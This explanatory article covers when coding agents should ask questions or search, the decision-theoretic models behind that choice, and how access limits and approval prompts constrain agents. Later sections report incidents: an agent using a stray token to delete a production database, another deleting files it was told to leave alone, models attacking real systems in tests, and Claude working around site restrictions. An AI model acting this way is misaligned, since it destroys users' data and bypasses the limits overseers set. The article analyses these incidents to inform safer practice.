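Asking helped a lot, but the agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the rest from the files they had. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks.

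Some failures came after the agent had the answer. In a separate run, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, it was wrong about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, and gave incomplete answers on another 2% to 15%. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, agents explained the requirement correctly but then failed to implement it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that badly formed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted any input into a list, which turned one kind of invalid data into a valid empty list, so no error appeared.

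Li, Wang and colleagues then let the same two models ask questions while they were coding. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, possibly because the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The stronger models might cope better, but the researchers didn't test them this way.

This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents had to start work to discover most of the blockers. But the SWE-Clar agents could also inspect the supplied files before asking. Both results support having the agent explore the code and documents, then ask its questions, and only then start to write code. If it discovers another gap while writing, it should ask again and check which parts of its existing code depended on the old assumption.

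### Questions and interruptions in daily use

Simulated colleagues can't show how often agents ask questions in practice. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), researchers analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

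| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
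| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude did the classifying, so the shares are approximate. Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

The most common reason for interrupting, in about a third of cases, was that a person knew something the agent needed or saw a mistake, and stepped in before the agent had asked. This works only while somebody who knows the answer is watching. A developer who had never heard of the 25% limit wouldn't interrupt an agent that was combining the discounts, and the mistake wouldn't appear in the data.

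People with more experience of Claude Code interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervised the agent, but in a different way. These users may also have given it harder tasks, which need more correction.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests which decisions people expect to make themselves. Across about 400,000 sessions, people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division is hard to apply when a business rule looks like a technical detail. The order of the discounts changes what customers pay, but in the code it only determines which line comes first, so an agent could easily settle it without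 asking.

### Asking about the 25% limit

The 25% limit is difficult mainly because the agent must first suspect that a rule exists. The developer's request, "let customers combine the coupon and the loyalty discount", contains no contradiction and no vague word like "quick". The agent's suspicion has to come from what it knows about shops or from the consequences of its own code.

The agent could calculate a few prices before it writes anything. With the coupon first, an €80 basket costs €63 (21.25% off), a €60 basket costs €45 (25% off) and a €40 basket costs €27 (32.5% off). The percentage discount grows as the basket shrinks, and the request sets no limit. The team could make this check more likely with a line in the instruction file: "Before changing prices, calculate the largest discount a customer could get and ask whether it is acceptable."

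Next, the agent should search the instruction files, the checkout code and the pricing channel. It won't find a limit there, and further searching is unlikely to help because these are the places where the team normally records pricing decisions.

The agent then has to find the right person to ask and word the question well. "Are there any other requirements?" is too broad, and the pricing manager can't answer "Should `apply_discounts()` cap its return value?" The developer who made the request might answer "No limit" without the authority to decide. A better message to the pricing manager would be: "With the coupon and the loyalty discount together, a €40 basket would cost €27, which is 32.5% off. Is there a maximum combined discount? If so, what should this customer pay?"

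The last question makes the answer harder to misinterpret. If the manager replied only "25%", the agent might apply the limit to the price after the coupon, or reduce the loyalty discount by a quarter. If the reply is "25% at most, so €30", the agent can check its interpretation against that price and add tests that expect €30 for the €40 basket, €45 for the €60 basket and €63 for the €80 basket. It should then record the rule in the checkout folder's instruction file.

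## When a question is worth a person's time

Even a well-worded question takes a few minutes of the pricing manager's day, and a manager who gets dozens will start to ignore them. An agent should ask a question when the expected loss that the answer prevents outweighs the interruption. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from having an answer before acting.

Suppose the agent lets customers combine the discounts without limit when there should be one. The shop then charges €3 too little on every €40 basket, and loses €1,500 if customers place 500 such orders before anyone notices. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a limit, the expected loss from not asking is €150, far more than the €15 or so that the manager's time might cost. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance of a limit is above 1%.

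A question isn't worth a person's time if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. If the agent would write the same code whatever the manager's reasons for the limit, it shouldn't interrupt anyone to ask about them.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that offers help. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the appointment by itself.

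Each choice has a value that depends on what the user wants. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Choice | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if not | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | Below 20% |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | Between 20% and 80% |
| Act | 1 | 0 | Above 80% |

The expected value of a choice is the average of its two possible values, weighted by their probabilities. When the probability is 50%, acting and doing nothing each have an expected value of 0.5, so asking is clearly best.

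These thresholds depend on how busy the user is. If a question is worth only 0.6 because the user is concentrating on something else, LookOut should ask only when the probability is between 40% and 60%. If it is worth less than 0.5, LookOut should never ask. Horvitz also found that users needed more time with long messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it.

For a coding agent, acting means writing code based on a guess. The agent can also look for the answer itself, an option this scheme leaves out.

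### Searching, asking or continuing other work

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and Wang added that option in a mathematical model. They introduce the model with an example of two coding agents that need the same person at the same time. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit a question, which waits until the person is available. The person answers at most one question per period. While it waits, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

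| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the information is in the records at all |
| α | Chance that one search finds it, if it is there |
| k | Number of failed searches so far |
| q(k) | Chance that the next search succeeds after k failures |
| a | Chance that the person is available in a given period |
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished |
| c | Cost of one search |
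| κ | Interruption fee, which the agent incurs when it submits a question |
| η | Cost of the person's time for answering, incurred only if the person answers |

The agents try to minimise the total expected cost. Because they never guess, the model covers only how best to fill a gap, not whether the gap is worth filling.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records. The chance that the next search succeeds is

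q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the chance that the information is there, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches fail, either because the information isn't there or because they miss it.

Now suppose an agent has no other work left, its question is waiting and the person is unavailable. It should search again if

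q(k)(η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the person's time (η) and the expected wait for the person (1/a periods at a cost of w each). The agent should therefore search as long as the chance of success times this saving is greater than the cost of the search.

In Wang and colleagues' example, w = 1, η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches (k) | Chance that the next search succeeds, q(k) | Expected saving, 3 × q(k) | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
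|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21.4% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 13.6% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent stops after five failures. It would not search much longer even if the person were hard to reach. If the person were available in only one period out of 60, a successful search would save 61 instead of 3, but the agent would still stop after nine failures, because each failure cuts the chance of success, eventually by about half.

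The interruption fee doesn't affect this rule, because an agent with a waiting question has already incurred it. The fee does affect when the agent asks. Searching once before asking, rather than asking at once, adds about 0.48 to the expected cost apart from the fee, and has a 30% chance of making the question unnecessary. It is therefore worthwhile only if 30% of the fee is more than 0.48, which means a fee above 1.60. The same calculation after each further failure gives these results:

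| Interruption fee (κ) | When the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.60 | At once |
| 1.60 to 3.06 | After one failed search |
| 3.06 to 5.96 | After two |
| 5.96 to 11.72 | After three |
| 11.72 to 23.00 | After four |
| 23.00 to 46.13 | After five |
| 46.13 to 93.07 | After six |

### How long to search for the 25% limit

Every search for the 25% limit, gap (d) in the checkout example, will fail, but the agent doesn't know that when it starts.

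Suppose the agent begins with the example's estimates and treats the instruction files, the checkout code and the pricing channel as one search each. After three failed searches, the chance that the limit is recorded anywhere has fallen from 60% to 16%. Asking the manager at this point is best if the interruption is between about six and twelve times as harmful as one period of delay. If it is less than 1.6 times as harmful, the agent should message the manager first and search while it waits.

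An agent with a good search tool should stop searching sooner, because a failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there. If each search had a 90% chance of finding a recorded limit, one failure would reduce the chance that the records contain such a limit to 13%, and an agent with a waiting question should stop after two failures instead of five.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

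An agent with plenty of other work may seem to have less reason to bother anyone. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose one search settles whether the answer is in the records (α = 1), there is a 50% chance that it is, and the interruption fee is 1. The other costs and the person's availability are as before. These are the expected total costs:

| Agent's situation | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
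|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because if it asks first, it might sit idle waiting for an answer. An agent with other work should ask first, because the person may answer while it does that work, whereas searching would delay it. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

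The saving here is tiny, but the pattern holds more widely. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues calculated. Letting agents withdraw a question always lowered the cost in these settings, and in 19% to 40% of them it also led to more human answers. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore end up with slower work.

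In the shop, the agent could message the pricing manager early and then build the form where customers enter both discounts, since the form doesn't depend on the limit. It should leave the price calculation until the answer arrives. In the model, agents can keep these two kinds of work apart, but real agents may struggle to. In the SWE-CLAR tests, both agents did much worse when they could ask questions while coding.

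### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, the others wait while the person answers one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each question by its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere can't always give the best order for answering if the score considers each task separately.

An example with three tasks shows this. In it, the person is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search is enough to tell whether the records contain an answer.

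| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance of finding the answer in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, which gives an expected cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the person. If the person answers B first, A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably find its own answer, leaving only C.

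Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random groups of three tasks, adding the third reversed the correct order of the first two in 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A simple ranking will therefore usually select the right question.

Wang and colleagues' own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, accounts for the other tasks without calculating every combination of them, which would quickly become impractical. It calculates the lowest expected loss for each task if it had a person to itself, and for each pair of tasks if they shared one. The extra loss from sharing is the pair's "price" of attention. For example, suppose two agents have no other work and can get their answers only from the person, who is available half the time. If each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average,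 so the price is 2.

The method estimates future cost by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. This choice is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed, the cost is at most twice the optimum.

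Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, where they could also calculate the optimum:

| Method | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise method instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise method | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
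| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The method did nearly as well on average without prices, so most of its saving over the three common rules comes from weighing searches against questions. The prices matter more when many agents share one person. In simulations with 48 tasks, they saved an average of 12.1%. When the person was always available, always asking, with the most urgent task first, was only 6.3% above the optimum, so a developer who answers immediately has little need for the weighing or the prices.

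### A trial with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues also had agents running GPT-6.1 Sol choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit, but the request didn't include the limit. Without it, an agent could still extract the suppliers' quotes and calculate the costs. Each search returned six documents, including drafts, old versions and requirements for other purchases, but only a successful search included the binding limit. The coordination method determined when each agent searched, worked or asked a person, and a script supplied the person's answers.

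The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that did not contain the limit. The pairwise method had the lowest average cost in all four settings, although it tied with two other methods in one of them. It helped most when the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost. In that setting, its average cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 both for always asking and for the method without prices.

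Each setting had only ten groups of four tasks, and results varied widely between groups because they depended heavily on when the person was available. The tasks were also much tidier than most coding work, and the method had the correct probabilities of a search succeeding because the researchers had set them.

### When the estimates, records or answers are wrong

A company would have to estimate how often its records contain an answer, how often a search finds it and how often people are available. Wang and colleagues tested wrong estimates on 144 of the four-task cases, for example by halving the estimated chance that the records contained the answer. With correct estimates, the cost was 0.10% above the optimum on average and 1.76% above it in the worst case. With wrong estimates, the average rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, but the worst case reached 10.26%. When the method underestimated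 the person's availability, it did slightly worse than the version without prices.

These were moderate errors, and a coding agent can be much further off. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studied a related decision, whether a small model should hand its task to a stronger one. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below the helper's chance minus the ratio of the penalty for handing over to the penalty for a wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to asking a person. If the person is right 95% of the time, and the penalty is 1 for asking and 20 for a mistake, the agent should ask when its own chance of being right is below 0.95 − 1/20, or 90%.

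The formula doesn't help an agent that puts its chance at 95% when it is really 60%. Shaikh proves that the extra cost depends on how accurate these estimates are, and concludes that improving them matters more than refining the rule for handing over. This fits the HiL-Bench results, where some models rarely asked because they were confident in false beliefs.

The model also treats everything an agent finds as correct, so the shop's outdated wiki page would count as a successful search. A rough correction is to reduce the saving by the expected harm from a wrong result. Suppose the harm from acting on a wrong rule is 20 and 10% of the answers found are wrong. In the earlier example, a successful search would then save 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent should stop after three failures instead of five. If 15% were wrong, it shouldn't search at all. In the trial, the agents avoided outdated documents,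 but each document had a revision number, a status and an issuer, and the prompt explained which ones to accept.

Human answers can be wrong too, for instance if the agent asks the developer instead of the pricing manager. The model leaves this out by assuming there is only one person to ask, who always knows the answer.

People also often check in for a while and answer several questions at once, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. So an agent should try to have its questions ready before the person arrives.

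### How late an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They used 84 tasks with missing information from three benchmarks, and supplied that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent normally needed. The agents couldn't ask, so the results don't depend on how well they notice gaps. These are some of the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

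| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Coding: the goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Coding: a rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Coding: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

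On the coding tasks, even very late answers helped, despite the warning in the paper's summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. One likely reason is that an agent can usually rewrite code, whereas the tool-use tasks were short and typically had one correct approach. Delay still wasted effort on the coding tasks, raising the average number of unnecessary actions before the answer arrived from 0.7 to 10.4.

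The coding results are rough because each row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model. On some tasks, the agents did better when they got the information slightly late than when they had it from the start, probably by chance. The models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) are about a year old.

In a separate test on office tasks, where the same three models could ask questions themselves, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini never asked.

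The 25% limit is the kind of rule in the fourth row, so the agent could probably still add it near the end of the task. But if the answer comes after the shop releases the code, customers will already have paid the wrong price, so the agent should get it before the release, even if the code is already finished.

### People with many agents

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe a company where many agents compete for people's attention. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." By August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees were directing worked six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

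Claude spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026), describes the figure as a share of delays, which would mean much less waiting. The engineer Lorin Hochstein supports the first reading, writing in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the agents spent more time waiting than working.

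Hochstein also points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In Wang and colleagues' model, it matters only to the extent that somebody needs the result, which w measures. A company loses almost nothing if an agent working on an optional clean-up waits overnight, but it loses sales if the wait delays a repair to the checkout. A company that tried to reduce the 80% for its own sake might interrupt people for work that could wait.

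Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents and sort their requests. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Coordinating agents therefore takes effort, which a company should count when it calculates what its agents save.

The study used internal data and 17 interviews, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Anthropic uses Claude unusually heavily, so most companies probably have fewer agents per person. The study doesn't measure how many of the agents' requests were necessary.

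A smaller company can do much of this with a shared list. Each agent would add its question, the work waiting on it and a deadline, and would remove the question if it found the answer elsewhere. The pricing manager could then answer several questions in one sitting, starting with those that block urgent work.

The model assumes a fixed chance that the records contain the answer to each task's question, but in a company, each recorded reply raises that chance for later tasks. If ten later tasks depend on the 25% limit, asking a person once and recording the reply can replace ten interruptions.

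## Knowledge, permissions and the actions an agent can safely take

Later agents can learn the shop's discount limit from a recorded answer, but not what they are allowed to do with its systems. Suppose an agent working on the checkout notices that the totals of some old orders are wrong by a cent. It knows how to correct them, and the password in the configuration file might give it the access to do so. But the developer asked only for a change to new orders, and nobody has decided that the old ones should change.

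Knowing how to do something, being technically able to do it and having the authority to do it are separate conditions. An agent's knowledge comes from its training and the text in its context window. Its abilities depend on the tools, credentials and network connections it can use. Authority comes from a person with the right to decide. An agent can lack any one of them:

| What the agent lacks | Example in the shop | Likely result |
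|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It may empty the test database and has the password, but doesn't know that a colleague is using the data | The colleague loses a day's work |
| Ability | It knows how to release the new code and has approval, but can't access the release system | The release waits for a person |
| Authority | It knows how to correct old orders and has a working password, but nobody has asked it to | Customers' records change without anyone having decided it |

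Software can check whether an agent is able to act much more easily than whether it has the authority to. A database accepts any permitted command that comes with a valid password, whatever the reason for it, so an agent that finds a working password can get in without knowing whether it is authorised to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

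### How much harm a mistake can do

The same mistake can be trivial or ruinous, depending on what the agent can access. Suppose a shop's coding agent writes a test that first deletes all orders, so that it always starts from the same state. This is normal practice on a test database. If the test runs on the live database, the shop loses up to an hour of orders, provided it makes hourly backups that the agent can't touch. If the agent's password for the live database also gives access to the backups, the shop may lose all its orders.

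Better documentation makes such mistakes rarer, but an organisation that runs many agents will still see some. If one task in 1,000 leads to such a mistake and the agents complete 200 tasks a week, the organisation should expect one about every five weeks. Instructions that prevented nine out of ten would still leave about one a year. Limiting access reduces the damage from all of them, including those that nobody foresaw.

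It also matters whether someone can undo the action. Git can restore old code, and a backup can restore deleted records. The shop can refund customers who paid too much, at some cost. But nobody can recall an email or undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, so reading data can have consequences as permanent as deleting it.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

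The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume with a single request that took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the desk and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

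Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Crane also says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, but adds that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment. Abdelwahab also concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

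Each side seems partly right. Railway offered tokens limited to a single environment, but its list includes no ordinary token that can only manage web addresses. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the addresses of its live site, even a token limited to the live environment might have allowed the deletion.

The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane, writing a little over a day after the deletion, believed they had disappeared with the volume because Railway stored them there. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same protection for deletions requested by programs.

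When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also cited a rule against destructive Git commands. A model writes such an explanation after acting, so it may not describe what led to the action. Although the rule was about Git, its purpose was clear enough, and having it in the prompt did not prevent the deletion.

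### The 48,218 deleted files

The second incident was described in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the best remaining account is second-hand. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data and told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone.

Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the files with a new one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent deleted the old copy, its clean-up followed the junctions and deleted those files too.

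The agent deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. Git protects code from an agent's mistakes only if a copy of the repository exists somewhere the agent can't delete it.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

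In the third case, a series of security tests, Claude models attacked real companies' systems after their prompts described a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had open internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, that partner built the evaluations in all four incidents, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one real company's website in four runs.

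The models could reach other people's systems, but one limit did work. Anthropic states that the evaluations ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

| Incident | Fact the agent lacked or ignored | Would a document or question have helped? | Limit that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion would destroy live data | Yes, if the agent had asked before deleting anything. But Crane didn't know what the token could do | No token for live storage anywhere the agent could find it |
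| Deleted files | The folders led to live files | A note about the junctions would probably have helped. A request to delete the old test copy would probably have got a yes | An account that could read the live files but not change them |
| Security tests | The targets were real | The prompt itself was wrong, and the people to ask may have shared the mistake | No connection to the internet |

In all three cases, a person could have approved the action, or answered a question about it, because of a false belief. A permission limit still works when everyone is mistaken about the action, but only if it is actually in place. So before an agent starts work, an engineer should log in with its account and confirm that the live system refuses access.

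### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

An agent on a developer's computer usually starts with the developer's access. It is safer to give it a separate account that can open only what its task requires. The company also has to remove other credentials from the files the agent can read, because one forgotten token can let the agent bypass all the other restrictions. Short-lived credentials help, since a forgotten one soon stops working. Railway's connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects to include.

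A test environment should have its own database and no route to the live one. Its data should be invented, because a copy of real customers' records can leak just as the originals can. The junctions show how a test copy can look separate when it isn't.

Backups belong in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open. They limit the damage from deletion but not from exposure, and the shop still loses whatever has changed since the last backup. A waiting period before permanent deletion prevents much of that loss if the agent can't shorten it and somebody notices the deletion in time.

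The company can require a person's approval for irreversible actions that an agent still has to perform. The system that receives the command should enforce that requirement. An agent can type "DELETE" into a box as easily as a person can, so Crane argues that confirmation should require something the agent can't do by itself, such as replying to a text message.

Many developers do not take these measures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Among them, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted their agents' access and only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

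Restrictions also sometimes block legitimate work, and the agent may then look for another way to finish the task. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic's October 2026 report describes most of Claude's unintended actions on outside websites as cases where Claude knew of a restriction and worked around it. Better documentation alone won't prevent this, so the company using the agent has to block the workarounds too. It can also word the error message to give the agent a proper next step: "This account cannot open live data. Ask the database team for a test database."

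### A rule for handing over a decision

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) has an agent hand the decision to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost would exceed a set budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a similar rule, but replaces the cost condition with one for forbidden actions. It also has the agent hand over the decision when it is unsure whether it has permission, which would cover an agent that finds somebody else's password.

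In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the confidence an agent needs to act without asking depends on how the cost of asking compares with the cost of an error, as with the question about the discount limit. If the manager's time costs €15 and wrong prices would cost €1,500, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. If it might expose customer records at a cost of €150,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%. Nobody can tell whether an agent's "99.99% sure" is accurate without watching tens of thousands of similar decisions. This is a good reason to make irreversibility a separate condition, so that the agent escalates irreversible actions however confident it is.

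*LoMASA* (2026) provides a small test of escalating decisions based on a system's confidence. It describes a sales assistant that settles price quotes for business customers and passes doubtful ones to people. Of the 49 risky quotes that none of its fixed rules covered, the system sent 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, but missed 15. It also sent the manager 90 quotes that didn't need attention, about eight for each one that did.

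The confidence estimate was useful, since a version with only the fixed rules caught none of the 49. Some misses were unavoidable because whether a quote turned out badly depended on the next day's costs. The system could not override the fixed rules and never violated them. The shop should likewise set firm limits for the dangers it can identify and rely on the agent's confidence only for the rest.

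### The unknown database password

Gap (e) in the checkout example concerns whether the password in the configuration file gives access to live customer data. The agent has new discount tests to run, and these tests create and delete orders.

All three of Roitman's conditions favour escalation. The agent can read the server's name and the label in the file, but the label may be wrong, so the agent's confidence should be low. If the database is live, the tests might delete real orders or copy customers' details into a log, which the shop may be unable to undo. The possible cost is also far above any sensible budget for a test run.

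Since even testing the password could expose customer records, the agent should look for an answer in the documentation, then ask the people who run the database: "I want to run tests that create and delete orders. Does the password in the checkout's configuration file give access to live customer data? Please check the server as well as the label. If it does, could I have a password for a test database?" While it waits, the agent can continue with tests that need no database.

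The request to check matters because the person who answers may be as mistaken as Crane was about the token. Once the team has supplied a password that works only on a test database, the next agent can run its tests without asking. They can still go wrong, but the team can rebuild the database in minutes, so the action no longer meets the conditions for escalation. Well-chosen limits on access therefore let an agent do more on its own.

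### What approval prompts catch

Many harnesses ask the user to approve an action just before the agent takes it. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests may be reasonable.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which were designed to go beyond its task. Participants who had to judge each action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones they saw. A second group, helped by an automated reviewer, approved 46.1%. A third group wrote its own rules first, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that those rules referred back to them. The third figure isn't directly comparable, because the rules had already decided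 some cases. Even in the first group, approval prompts stopped only about 60% of the excessive actions.

Surveys suggest that people pay less attention to permission requests as they see more of them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

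Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to take the same care when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Approving access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review was the least common of these habits, but 21% of respondents did it often.

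Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long respondents had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions. These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible. The researchers also did not ask about lists of pre-approved commands.

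Reading permission prompts carefully isn't enough, because a prompt may not include what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

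A developer at the shop who has approved `make test-checkout` a hundred times will approve it again, although its effect depends on which database is set in the configuration file that day. A more useful prompt would be: "This will delete all orders in the database `shop-main`, which holds 212,000 customer records." The developer would still need to know whether `shop-main` is live. Thoughtworks' *The missing link in autonomous decision-making* warns that human oversight becomes a "rubber stamp" when the reviewer lacks the same unwritten knowledge as the agent.

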